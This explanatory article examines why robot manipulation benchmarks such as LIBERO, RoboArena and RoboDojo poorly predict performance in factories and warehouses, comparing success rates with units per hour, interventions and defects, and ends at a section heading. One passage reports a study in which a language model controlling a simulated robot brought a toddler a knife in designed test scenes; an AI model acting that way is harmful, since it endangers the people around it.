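# Why robot manipulation benchmarks poorly predict real deployment in factories and warehouses

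## What benchmarks measure and what factories and warehouses require

Robot manipulation is the branch of robotics that deals with handling objects, including grasping, releasing, pushing, pulling, and fitting them together. Factories have used robot arms for this work since the 1960s, mostly on jobs where every part arrives in the same place and orientation. Researchers now want robots that can handle unfamiliar objects and layouts. They track progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules. The usual score is the share of short attempts that succeed.

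A company that uses a robot on a packing line or beside a milling machine measures different things than a benchmark does. Over months of continuous work, its managers want to know how many items the robot handles in an hour, how often someone has to help it, what it breaks and what it costs. It is unsettled whether a good benchmark score predicts good results on these measures. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, lists this among the field's open questions.

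### Policies, and how a VLA learns

A policy is the program that turns what a robot senses into what it does. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Yang, Eppner and colleagues, 2025) writes it as a function $\pi: \mathcal{O} \rightarrow \mathcal{A}$, from observations to actions. The observations are usually camera images and joint angles, and the actions are small motion commands, often twenty or more a second. The program is now usually a trained neural network, but a hand-written controller also fits the definition.

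A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy that takes images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Its developers do not start from nothing. They take a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text from the web, which can tell a mug from a banana before it has ever moved an arm. They adapt it to output motions, often by adding a second, smaller network for the purpose. Then they train it on demonstrations. A person steers a robot through a task by remote control, which roboticists call teleoperation, while a computer records the images and the commands. The training procedure adjusts the network until, for the same images, it outputs roughly the commands that the person gave. In symbols, it looks for the policy that solves

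$$\min_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(\pi(o_t,\ell),\,a_t\big)$$

where $o_t$ is the observation at recorded moment $t$, $\ell$ the instruction, $a_t$ the person's action, $N$ the number of recorded moments and $\mathcal{L}$ a penalty that grows as the policy's action departs from the person's. The name for this is behavioural cloning. Most recent VLAs for manipulation predict a chunk of future actions at a time, because small errors then pile up more slowly.

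*$\pi_0$* (2024), the paper on a widely used VLA of that name, gives an idea of how much data training takes. The developers first trained the model on about 10,000 hours of their own recordings, covering 68 tasks on seven robot set-ups, and on a public collection from 22 robots. After this pre-training the model could follow commands and attempt many tasks, though only with rudimentary skill. For harder jobs they added fine-tuning, which is further training on carefully chosen demonstrations of one job. The simplest of these jobs needed five hours of demonstrations, and the most complex, such as folding laundry, needed 100 hours or more. Some developers also let the policy learn from its own attempts and from an expert's corrections, but Kadam and Parsa describe fine-tuning on demonstrations as the default.

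### One rollout, step by step

Most VLAs are also fine-tuned before they are tested on a benchmark. VLA papers most often report results on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a single robot arm. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark to study how a robot learns tasks one after another without forgetting the earlier ones, and supplied 50 teleoperated demonstrations for each of its 130 tasks. Other researchers have since used it as a general test, mostly on four groups of ten tasks, called suites.

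A rollout, also called a trial or an episode, is one recorded attempt at a task, from a prepared starting state to success, failure or timeout. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) describes how rollouts work in LIBERO. The simulator loads one of 50 stored starting states for the task, which in the Object suite means seven objects on a table. The policy receives camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket". It predicts a chunk of actions, the simulated arm carries out some of them, and the policy then receives new images. The policy's settings determine how many actions the arm carries out before each update. Among the ten VLAs tested in the paper, the default ranged from 7 to 50. At LIBERO's rate of 20 actions a second, 50 actions last two and a half seconds.

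The success test is a short list of logical conditions on the objects, such as the soup being in the basket. The simulator tracks every object's position, so it can check these conditions exactly. A rollout ends in success as soon as all the conditions hold, or in failure if time runs out first. Ide and colleagues allowed 280 steps (14 seconds of robot time) in the Object suite and 520 steps (26 seconds) in the suite of longer tasks. *E0.5* (2026), which introduces a policy of that name, allowed 400 and 700 steps on the same suites.

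Then comes the reset, which returns the robot and the objects to a prepared starting state. A simulator does it instantly, whereas with a real robot a person usually does it by hand. After the last rollout the tester takes the average. The success rate is

$$\hat{S} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Y_i$$

where $N$ is now the number of rollouts and $Y_i$ is 1 if rollout $i$ met the success test within the time limit and 0 if it did not. Ten tasks with 50 starting states each make 500 rollouts a suite. E0.5 succeeded in 497, 497, 493 and 491 of them on the four suites, which is 98.9% overall. Ide and colleagues add that such a figure belongs to the model together with the conditions of the test, including the starting states, the wording of the instruction and the number of actions between looks.

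The average success rate records only whether each rollout succeeded. A policy that finishes the soup task in 13 seconds scores the same as one that finishes it in five. NVIDIA's July 2026 post *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* describes a robot that had to put all the plastic bottles into a bin. It put an orange in with them, and the attempt still met the specification.

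### The main kinds of benchmark

LIBERO is a simulated task suite, the type of benchmark that VLA papers use most. Simulation is cheap, and any laboratory can repeat the test. *CALVIN* (Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2021) is an older example. It simulates a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a button, a switch and some coloured blocks, in four versions that differ in texture and layout. The policy receives five instructions in a row, for example to open the drawer, push a block in, take it out again, stack it and close the drawer. The official protocol runs 1,000 such chains, and the score is the average number of instructions the policy completes before it fails, out of 5. *Chain of World* (2026) reports 4.47 for a policy trained on all four desks, and 4.21 when the test desk was left out of training.

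RoboCasa, which tests policies in simulated kitchens, is much harder. *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) expanded it to 365 household tasks and 2,500 kitchens for training. Four policies were trained on 300 of the tasks and tested on 50. The best averaged 20% success, with 43% on tasks that need a single skill, such as opening a drawer, and 4.4% on multi-step tasks that were missing from the training data. Most simulated suites train and test policies in the same simulator. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues) instead used simulation to test policies trained only on recordings of real robots, and the best succeeded in 28% of rollouts.

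Another approach is to send every laboratory the same physical objects. *Benchmarking in Manipulation Research* (2015) introduced the Yale-CMU-Berkeley (YCB) set, a collection of everyday objects with three-dimensional scans and suggested test procedures. For assembly work, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has designed task boards. On the first, according to NIST, the robot inserts pegs, meshes gears and plugs in electrical connectors. For the third, NIST asks for 32 trials and a summary of speed, completion and reliability, with speed measured over the whole board. This is closer to how a factory measures performance than most benchmarks are. Chen, Kimble and colleagues (2026) point out in *ManipulationNet* that the weakness of object sets is that nobody checks whether each laboratory followed the procedure.

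Competitions solve that problem by bringing teams together under the same conditions. The Amazon Picking Challenge, which ran from 2015 to 2017, scored teams' robots on how many items they could pick from shelves or stow in a fixed time. But travelling with a robot is expensive, and no one can exactly recreate the event afterwards.

Leaderboards on real robots are newer. In RoboArena, seven institutions use the same model of robot, and a tester compares two policies without knowing which is which. According to Kadam and Parsa, more than 600 of these comparisons produced a more accurate ranking than a single central evaluation did. A buyer can learn from a ranking which policy is better, but not how often either one works. ManipulationNet, by Chen and colleagues, sends identical kits to laboratories and checks the results centrally.

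### An hour at a picking station

In many online retailers' warehouses, a conveyor brings plastic totes of stock to a station, where a worker or a robot moves the items a customer ordered into another container. If a robot does it, a camera photographs the tote, software picks a spot to grip, and the arm lowers a suction cup, lifts the item, passes it over a barcode scanner and releases it above the customer's container. The cycle time is how long one complete repetition takes. If that is six seconds, including the wait for fresh totes, a robot that never stopped would complete 600 cycles in an hour.

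Sometimes the robot does stop, because a tote jams or a plastic bag sticks to the suction cup, and someone has to come. Any moment when a person must stop, correct, restart or clear up after the robot is an intervention, which warehouse staff often call an assist. If there are four in an hour and each takes 90 seconds, the robot has 54 minutes left, enough for 540 six-second cycles. In 27 of these the cup comes up empty, which loses only six seconds because the robot can try again. Three more end in a defect, a failure that a person has to put right, such as a crushed box or two items where the customer ordered one. The robot puts the other 510 items where they should be.

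The station's output is therefore 510 units per hour (UPH), the number of items the robot handles correctly in an hour. Scored like a benchmark, the same hour would have a success rate of 94%, or 510 divided by 540. That figure would leave out the four interventions and count the three defects the same as three empty grips.

### An hour at a machine-loading station

Loading a machine tool is a slower job. When a computer-controlled lathe finishes cutting a metal part, its door opens, the robot takes the part out, puts a fresh piece of metal (a blank) into the clamp and withdraws, and the door closes. If the cutting takes 180 seconds and the exchange takes 20, the cycle time is 200 seconds and the station makes 18 parts an hour.

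In the machine-loading job, the lathe limits output. A robot that made the exchange in ten seconds would raise output only to about 19 parts an hour, while a robot twice as fast at the picking station would pick nearly twice as many items, as long as totes kept coming. The machine-loading robot needs to repeat the same few movements accurately, hour after hour. If a metal shaving has lodged in the clamp, the blank sits crooked. A sensor may detect this and stop the machine, and a ten-minute intervention then means three fewer parts. Without the sensor, the lathe may cut a part that has to be scrapped, and perhaps break a tool. Someone also has to refill the tray of blanks periodically, but a site would not normally count this planned work as an intervention.

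### Three kinds of robot

The robots tested in benchmarks are mostly a different kind of machine from the robots used in warehouses, though people who read about both may well assume they are the same.

The lathe's robot is most likely a scripted industrial arm. An engineer has programmed its path point by point, and a tray or fixture holds each blank in the programmed position. The arm repeats the motion very precisely but does not adapt on its own. If the blank lies two centimetres to the left, the gripper may close on air, so the engineering effort goes into keeping every blank in place. Chen and colleagues cite an International Federation of Robotics count of more than 4.3 million industrial robots at work, and note that their success is concentrated in controlled factory settings. NIST's *Benchmarking protocols evaluating small parts robotic assembly systems* gives reasons why robots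 have not spread further in assembly: parts vary, tolerances are tight, and the robots are not cost-effective enough, which matters most to small manufacturers who make many products in small numbers.

The warehouse's robot is more likely a specialised picking system. It uses machine learning, typically a neural network that uses camera images of the tote to rate possible places to grip. It also relies on a good deal of ordinary engineering, such as a motion planner, a suction cup suited to the stock, and a rule for when to retry and when to call a person. The system can often pick items that are new to it, but no one could tell it to do a different task, such as folding a shirt.

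The robot-learning literature is mostly about generalist policies, in which one network does many tasks, sometimes on several different robots, and an instruction selects the task. VLAs are the best-known type. Some developers instead start from video-generation models, so the policy predicts both what the camera will see next and how to move. According to Kadam and Parsa, the Gemini 4 models that Google announced in October and November 2026 plan the task, then write and run the code that controls the arm.

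Most recent benchmark papers test generalist policies, while most robots working in factories and warehouses are scripted arms or specialised systems. A LIBERO score and a warehouse's units-per-hour (UPH) figure therefore usually come from different kinds of system. The table below compares the two settings, regardless of the robot used. Its benchmark column follows LIBERO where the benchmark suites differ.

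| | Typical benchmark | Factory or warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of work | One rollout of well under a minute | Cycle after cycle, for whole shifts and months |
| Starting state | Prepared, with a reset after every attempt | Whatever the last cycle left behind |
| Objects | A fixed set, known in advance | Whatever stock or parts arrive, rare items included |
| Speed | A time limit; finishing early earns nothing | Cycle time and units per hour |
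| Failure | Scores zero, whatever the consequences | Lost seconds, or a defect that someone must put right |
| Human help | Resets fall outside the score | Every intervention takes a worker's time |
| Main figure | Success rate | Units per hour, interventions, defects and cost |

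## What it would mean for a benchmark to predict deployment, and what the record shows

The two settings in that table differ in almost every row, but these differences alone do not show whether benchmark scores predict deployment. That depends on what the reader of a score wants to know.

A benchmark could predict deployment in three ways. A buyer may want it to predict level, so that a policy that succeeds in 95% of benchmark rollouts also succeeds in about 95% of its cycles on site. A researcher choosing between two ways of training a robot needs it to predict only ranking, so that the policy with the higher score is also the better one on site. A plant manager may want it to predict only fitness for use, meaning whether the system performs well enough to save at least as much as it costs.

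Write $S_i$ for the benchmark score of policy $i$ and $F_i$ for its result in the field. The claims are then

$$\text{level: } F_i \approx g(S_i) \qquad \text{ranking: } S_i > S_j \Leftrightarrow F_i > F_j \qquad \text{fitness: } S_i \ge s^{*} \Leftrightarrow F_i \ge f^{*}$$

where $g$ is some known conversion (in the simplest case, no conversion at all), $f^{*}$ is the bar on site and $s^{*}$ is the benchmark score that corresponds to it. Level is the strongest claim. If it holds closely, ranking and fitness mostly come with it, except where two policies are nearly equal or one sits right at the bar. Ranking on its own gives neither of the others.

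In a hypothetical example, a warehouse tries three policies at a picking station and will keep a robot only if at least 98% of its attempts succeed.

| Policy | Success on the benchmark | Success on site | Clears the 98% bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 88% | No |
| B | 91% | 79% | No |
| C | 84% | 61% | No |

The benchmark put the policies in the right order, so the rank correlation, which compares only the two orders, is 1.00. The Pearson correlation, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line, is 0.996. But a manager who took A's 96% as a forecast expected four failures in 100 picks and got 12, and none of the three robots was kept. Neither coefficient reflects this gap, because both equal 1 for points on any rising straight line, even one far below the benchmark scores. A benchmark could also separate usable systems from unusable ones but get the order within each group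 wrong, which would suit the manager but be little help to the researcher.

### Ranking

Most of the evidence that benchmarks predict something concerns ranking, and much of it rests on RoboArena (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), a leaderboard built on blind comparisons of two policies at a time. The tester chooses a task, arranges a scene, writes an instruction, and runs one policy and then the other from closely matched starting states. The tester then records which policy did better and why, and gives each a progress score from 0 to 100.

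The ranking comes from a formula, the Bradley-Terry model, which belongs to the same family as the Elo ratings of chess players:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)}}$$

Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the abilities of the two policies. The ranking orders the policies by the abilities that best fit all the recorded preferences. Atreya and colleagues added terms for task difficulty, since a task that both policies fail, or both complete, gives little evidence about which is better. They judged their ranking more accurate than a central evaluation's because it was closer to the order they got by running all seven policies on all the tested tasks, 4,284 episodes in total.

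The ranking contains no information about absolute performance, because the formula uses only the difference between two policies' abilities. Suppose testers prefer whichever policy finishes the task, and ignore ties. A policy that succeeds in 99% of attempts then beats one that succeeds in 90% by 11 to 1, and a policy that succeeds in 10% beats one that succeeds in 1% by the same ratio. Both pairs are the same distance apart in the ranking, though a warehouse might keep the 99% robot and would reject the 10% one. The difficulty terms do not help, because adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the odds unchanged. The progress scores do carry some information about absolute performance, for the tasks that testers happened to choose.

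RoboLab, the simulated benchmark for policies trained only on real recordings, has the best claim to have reproduced this ranking. NVIDIA reports on the RoboLab leaderboard that its rankings correlate strongly with RoboArena's, and concludes that policies rank in the simulator as they do in the real world. This is a considerable achievement for a simulator, since the policies could not have done well by memorising its scenes.

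But the "real world" in this claim is another benchmark. The policies that Yang and colleagues tested in RoboLab had been trained on DROID, a public collection of recordings from one type of robot set-up, and RoboArena's testers use the same set-up. RoboLab's tasks all involve household picking and placing. The policies were also easy to tell apart. In the paper's main comparison, the five success rates were 28.0%, 15.5%, 7.2%, 5.0% and 3.4%. It is much harder for a buyer to rank two systems that both work most of the time. If a comparison covers only four policies, a random ranking has a one in 24 chance of being exactly right.

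The agreement is weaker in *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tested 30 policies on 42 simulated tasks and ten of those policies on real robots as well. $\pi_{0.5}$, a successor to $\pi_0$, ranked first of the ten both in simulation and on the real robots. However, InternVLA-A1 ranked eighth in simulation and second on the real robots, while StarVLA-α dropped from fourth to eighth. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores works out to 0.58. Leaving out InternVLA-A1 alone raises it to 0.77, so a correlation based on only ten policies is not very reliable.

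Some of this disagreement is noise, though probably not most of it. When Chen and colleagues repeated the real test three times for three of the policies, the overall scores had a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points, and InternVLA-A1 was 3 points ahead of third place. The two halves of RoboDojo do not contain matching tasks, so comparing them is not a clean test of how well simulation transfers to reality. In their explanation, camera noise, small calibration errors, motor delays and drift that builds up over a rollout can make a policy that did well in simulation do badly on a real robot.

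Models' ranking can change even within one simulator. Twelve of RoboDojo's simulated tasks run in two versions, a standard scene and a randomised one with different lighting, backgrounds and objects and up to 25 pieces of clutter. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA scored highest in the standard scenes, with 21.98 out of 100, but came seventh in the randomised scenes, with 1.57. The randomised ranking is presumably more relevant to a warehouse whose stock and layout keep changing, but the standard scenes count for half of the published score on these tasks.

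A benchmark's overall score also depends on which tasks go into the average. The simulated benchmark RoboColiseum tested four general-purpose language models in October 2026, all with the same control software. According to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, the models were far ahead of specialised robot policies at following instructions and understanding space, but all four were behind a specialised policy called Paimon on general manipulation, such as opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. General manipulation matters a lot to a factory, and an overall score that mixes the two groups of tasks can rank the wrong system first.

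A correlation that held for past systems can fail for new ones. Playground, a company that sells robot evaluations, combines many robot benchmarks into a single rating. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.81 between the ratings of 21 language models and their scores on coding tests, which makes sense because these models control robots by writing code. But two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, rated 382 and 190 points, respectively, above what the older models' trend predicted from their coding scores. A gap of 400 points means ten times the odds of winning, so the trend underestimated GPT-6.2 Astra's odds about ninefold.

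None of these comparisons includes a working site. RoboArena uses real robots, but in university laboratories, where a person arranges the scene before each comparison. The evidence supports a modest version of the ranking claim, that two benchmarks tend to agree on which policies are better when the policies differ a lot and the benchmarks use the same robot for similar tasks. These comparisons don't show whether the ranking would hold in the sixth hour of a shift.

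### Level

The same policy's success rate can differ even between benchmarks. $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 28.0% of rollouts in RoboLab, 6.9% in RoboDojo's simulated half and 12.8% in its real half. Each figure may be accurate for its own tasks, but a buyer forecasting $\pi_{0.5}$'s success on a packing line would have no reason to start from one rather than another.

RoboDojo's developers took care to make its real-robot half fair and hard to game. It has 18 tasks, six on each of three two-armed robots, and the policies trained on 100 demonstrations of each task. Before each trial, an operator lays a transparent image of the planned layout over the live camera picture and moves the objects until the two match. Each policy gets ten trials per task, 180 in all, and three people score the recordings without knowing which policy they are watching. No company helps run the official evaluation.

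In July 2026 the best policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, completed 23 of its 180 trials (12.8%). People steering the same robots by remote control completed every trial, so the tasks were possible. $\pi_{0.5}$ averaged 22.9 out of 100 when given credit for partial progress, so it often got partway through a task without finishing.

That average covers very uneven results. On one of the robots, InternVLA-A1 stacked bowls successfully in 70% of trials and $\pi_{0.5}$ in 60%, but none of the ten policies plugged in a charger or even earned partial credit. On another robot, whose tasks included hanging mugs and capping a pen, $\pi_{0.5}$ was the only policy with any successes, two in 60 trials. The 12.8% average is therefore not useful to a factory that needs bowls stacked or chargers plugged in.

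These figures soon went out of date. Until the summer, the leading policies on such tests were mostly VLAs and other networks built for robots. In the autumn, language-model agents took the top places. These are general-purpose models that look at camera images and write code to move the robot, with little or no training on robot demonstrations of the task. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, introduces one such test on a simulated humanoid robot. Each model practises five times on each of ten tasks and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It is then scored on ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details.

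In July 2026 these models still did poorly on their own. Anthropic found that letting them supervise a VLA worked far better than letting them control the arm directly, but the combination did worse than the VLA alone, except on tasks the VLA could not do at all. By December, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had beaten the best VLAs at manipulation, according to results cited in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026).

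Playground's ratings also show the change. From August 2025 to August 2026, the leading policy's odds of beating a fixed rival rose 2.4-fold, and over the next three months they rose more than ninefold. On November 23, GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, favored about 100 to 1 over $\pi_0$, and another language model ranked second. Nine of the top ten systems were less than three months old. On precision tasks, such as fitting one part into another, Playground's ratings showed no progress in the year to August, but the leader's odds then rose 21-fold by November.

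The gap between easy and hard tasks has stayed wide. Playground has followed five benchmarks since January 2025. In August 2026, the leading policy succeeded at least 80% of the time on a quarter of their tasks, and by late November that share had grown to 43%. On the hardest tasks of RoboDojo-RC, a test on real robots, the best language model finished about 10%, taking roughly half an hour for each one it finished. Playground projects that this completion rate will reach 90% within a year if the recent pace holds, or about 25% at the slower pace of the past two years. These projections are far apart, which suggests that three months of data can't support a reliable forecast.

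Five days after Playground published its analysis, results appeared from a new test called Robots' Last Exam, which puts models into ten real workplace scenes, including making bubble tea, making coffee and working a till. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the models that had just driven the fastest rise in Playground's rating, both scored zero on manipulation, according to the headline of 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026). The two results are compatible because a rating of 100 to 1 against $\pi_0$ measures only a lead over an older model, and a model can be far ahead of one that hardly ever succeeds while still rarely succeeding itself.

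Even benchmarks run in the same month can leave a reader unsure how well a model performs. In October, GPT-6 Astra scored 75.99% overall in RoboColiseum. That month it also scored 28.97 points on RoboDojo-Agent, a version of RoboDojo for agents, where a system from the Chinese company Manifold AI led with 46.58, as the technology site 雷峰网 reported in *登顶 RoboDojo-Agent，Manifold AI 流形空间给「机器人自进化」技术路线立标杆*. The two scores use different scales and tasks, so they cannot both forecast the same thing, and most likely neither forecasts performance at a particular site.

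Some people in the field are trying to close the gap by building tests around real jobs. The founders of Robocurve, a start-up that scores AI models on robots, write in their profile on the investor Y Combinator's website that models which look strong in simulation can show large gaps in the real world, and that good real-world tests need people who know the job as well as people who know robots. They have a product to sell, but their description of the problem matches the figures above.

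### Fitness for use

Rivière and Denain, who work at the research institute Epoch AI, asked more directly what robots are ready for. In February 2026, in *Where Autonomy Works*, they graded tasks on a five-step scale: early research stage, significant limits in the lab, validated in the lab, pilot deployment and production deployment. For each task they looked at whichever robot did best, and they weighed reliability, speed, cost and transfer, which means whether a skill carries over to new objects and places. They left out robots that follow a script. These are their grades for the five industrial tasks:

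| Task | What robots had shown | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble IKEA furniture | One robot positioned the planks of a simple shelf, and a person did the screwing | Early research stage |
| Connect cables inside a PC case | Robots plugged connectors into open, easily reached ports, but none had tried the full task | Significant limits in the lab |
| Insert small objects such as keys | Several skills, typically three to five times slower than a person, with no transfer to new objects | Significant limits in the lab |
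| Sort packages on a conveyor | One uncut hour at a claimed 95% accuracy, about four times slower than a worker | Validated in the lab |
| Pick and place items of varying weight and fragility | Regular work in warehouses, at over 99% reliability | Production deployment |

The grades do not follow the success rates. The highest success rate that Rivière and Denain cite for any of the five tasks is 100%, but that task has the second-lowest grade. The rate comes from a laboratory test in which a robot inserted four types of connector, taking 27 seconds for each insertion. The connectors were rigid, while the cables inside a PC bend and sag in a cramped space. The package-sorting robot had a lower success rate but a higher grade, because what it did in that hour was close to the actual job.

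A factory case also shows the difference between a demonstration and a job. The battery maker CATL says its humanoid robots plug connectors with flexible cables into battery packs with 99% reliability, as fast as a person. This is the company's own claim about one well-defined station. It may well be true, but it did not persuade Rivière and Denain that robots could wire up a PC.

The only industrial task with the top grade received it because robots already do it in real workplaces. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, a wheeled robot with a single arm, unloads heavy cardboard boxes from containers onto a conveyor at customers such as Gap, apparently faster than people do. Rivière and Denain estimate that it costs $300,000 to $500,000. An employee has to bring it to the right place, and from there it works by itself. They also cite Amazon's Vulcan, which picks and stows items in the company's warehouses.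 The reliability figure comes from interviews with roboticists, who put it above 99% and possibly at 99.9%, a tenfold difference in failures. Interviews are weaker evidence than a controlled test, but these concern the actual work, which no benchmark score does.

The grades predate the autumn's rise of language-model agents, so some of the lower ones may be out of date. The top grade is less likely to be out of date, because the systems in commercial use do simpler jobs for which engineers had already built specialised machines. Better generalist policies would matter most in the rows above it.

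A system can also fall short of the bar for reasons that a success rate doesn't measure. In the real-robot half of RoboDojo, a policy called DM0 often sent unstable commands that made the arms move erratically, and people had to watch it closely and sometimes intervene. In simulation, the same behaviour only lowers a score that was already near zero. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found a similar gap in a domestic setting. Five Claude models nearly always behaved safely when they answered written questions about everyday situations. When the models controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they did much worse, and the smallest, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenes to provoke failures, so the rate doesn't measure how often this would happen in real homes, but the results show that good performance in one kind of test may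 not carry over to another, even when both use the same situations.

### Why so few systems have both kinds of result

A direct test of any of the three claims would score a set of policies on a benchmark, put them all to work at the same job and compare the two sets of results. The closest thing to this is a pair of related models from Physical Intelligence, which developed $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$. In February 2026 the company described trials of a newer model, $\pi_{0.6}$, with two robotics firms. According to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026), a laundry robot at Sea Breeze Cleaners ran without human help 92% of the time, and a warehouse robot packed 165 items an hour.

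Nobody could have worked out either figure from $\pi_{0.5}$'s 12.8% in RoboDojo. That doesn't show the benchmark was wrong, because $\pi_{0.6}$ is a different model doing different tasks, 92% is a share of running time rather than of attempts, and the company chose which trials to write about. The comparison mostly shows how much benchmark scores and company reports differ as evidence, even within one family of models.

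A selection problem underlies this. To estimate how well $S$ predicts $F$, a researcher needs both numbers for the same systems. Stretch has a field record but no RoboArena rating, and it could not easily get one, since every policy there controls the same model of arm with the same two-fingered gripper. Most policies on RoboArena and RoboDojo have a score but no record of paid work. Companies rarely enter their deployed systems in benchmarks because they have little to gain from being ranked on household tasks. Most benchmarked policies are research models that fail most of the time, so they are rarely deployed.

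The few systems with both a benchmark score and a deployment result are unlikely to be typical. If a company tries out only policies with excellent benchmark scores, the scores will be nearly the same and will appear to predict very little, even if they would be a good guide across the whole range. Publicity has the opposite effect. Companies write about the sites where a robot worked and rarely about high-scoring policies that failed, so the published cases make high scores look safer than they are. Nobody can correct for these effects without knowing how strong each one is.

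People who build and use benchmarks can fairly answer much of this by saying that they never meant to forecast anything. A benchmark lets researchers compare methods on equal terms and at low cost, and find out what to work on next. The robotics newsletter It Can Think, in *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?*, recommends tournament ratings because running robots is expensive and a tournament shows how competitive a model is with few evaluations. RoboDojo's developers say that its real-world half does not measure direct transfer from simulation. A comparison can also be very useful to industry without predicting any site's results. Rivière and Denain describe a Toyota Research Institute study that compared one pretrained model, fine-tuned for each task, with policies trained from scratch for single tasks. Over 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated rollouts, the pretrained model did as well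 or better on nearly all tasks. A company deciding how to train its own robot can use that result, whatever the success rates were.

The answer holds for the ranking claim as long as no one manipulates the ranking, and a benchmark's popularity makes manipulation more likely. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, from the newsletter It Can Think, describes teams that volunteered to judge policies for RoboArena and often left assigned evaluations unfinished. If a team dropped the comparisons that its own policy was losing, its rating would rise without any change in the policy.

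Not everyone in the field keeps to the modest claim. NVIDIA presents simulation as a proxy for real-world performance, arguing that testing real robots is slow, expensive and hard to repeat. Because this treats simulation as a forecast, it needs evidence from working sites. Agreement with RoboArena is a start, but it doesn't establish what level of performance a buyer can expect or whether a robot is fit for use.

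## What a high simulation score is evidence of

Without field results, a buyer has to judge a policy by its benchmark scores, which usually come from LIBERO. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) counted 79 papers with LIBERO results in March 2026 alone. Many of the scores are above 95%, and readers often take them as a sign that a policy is good at handling objects in general. Jiang and colleagues audited LIBERO and four other simulated benchmarks to test that inference.

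Under a strict rule, a score is evidence of a skill only if a policy without the skill could not reach it. A high LIBERO score is like a pass in a written driving test that candidates can pass by memorising the answer key. Someone who passes may drive well, but the pass is not evidence of that.

A softer version of the rule uses odds. Let $K$ mean that a policy has the skill and $H$ that it scores high. Then

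$$\frac{P(K\mid H)}{P(\neg K\mid H)}=\frac{P(H\mid K)}{P(H\mid \neg K)}\times\frac{P(K)}{P(\neg K)}$$

The middle fraction measures how strongly a high score supports the claim that a policy has the skill. If every policy with the skill scores high, but so do 80% of the policies without it, a high score multiplies the odds that a policy has the skill by only 1.25. Nobody knows these proportions for real benchmarks, but a single unskilled policy with a top score would disprove the strict rule that only skilled policies score high.

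### A small policy that cannot read

Jiang and colleagues built such a policy for LIBERO. Their probe has 0.09 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), against 7 billion for OpenVLA, a well-known VLA. It combines an image network with a small second network that outputs the actions. It has no language encoder and no pretraining on robot data, although people usually assume that a top LIBERO score requires understanding the instruction, a large network and a lot of such pretraining. The probe receives a code for the task instead of the instruction, which works because LIBERO's instructions come from a fixed public list.

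They ran the same kind of probe on CALVIN, the original 24-task RoboCasa, RoboTwin 2.0 (a benchmark for two-armed robots), and SimplerEnv (which reproduces real robot set-ups in simulation).

| Benchmark | Probe | Best published result at the time |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, Spatial suite | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| LIBERO, Object suite | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| LIBERO, Goal suite | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| LIBERO, Long suite | 92.4% | 98.8% |
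| CALVIN, unseen desk | 3.24 of 5 tasks | 4.78 of 5 tasks |
| RoboTwin 2.0, randomised scenes | 59.4% | 96.1% |
| RoboCasa | 18.8% | 79.2% |
| SimplerEnv | 0.0% | 97.9% |

On three of the four LIBERO suites, the probe came within a point of the best result. These scores are slightly inflated because Jiang and colleagues saved several versions during training and reported whichever scored best on the test, which LIBERO allows because it has no separate validation set. The last saved versions averaged 95.1% instead of 97.6%, still a high score for a policy that cannot read instructions. The probe was far behind on RoboTwin 2.0 and RoboCasa, where objects and scenes vary much more, so a high score on those benchmarks is better evidence than one on LIBERO.

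In *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026) replaced the trained policy with a program that stores about 137,000 moments from LIBERO's demonstrations. During a rollout, the program looks up the 13 stored moments that most resemble the current one, at most one from each demonstration, and blends the actions that the human operators took next. It succeeded in 91.7% of rollouts, compared with 97.7% for $\pi_{0.5}$ and 82.2% for SmolVLA, a small VLA, in the same tests.

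Looking up demonstrations works on LIBERO because the test scenes hardly differ from them. Ide and colleagues found that in six of the Object suite's ten tasks, the target object is in the same position in all 50 starting states. In the other four, its position varies by at most 1.9 cm. All of these positions are within 5 mm of the object's starting position in a demonstration.

These results show that copying would be enough to succeed, but not that the leading VLAs succeed that way. Grachev and colleagues did find that the VLAs' actions stay close to the demonstrations. For five of the eight VLAs they could compare, the actions were closer to the lookup program's output than were the actions in demonstrations kept out of the program's memory.

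### Fitting the test, and training next to it

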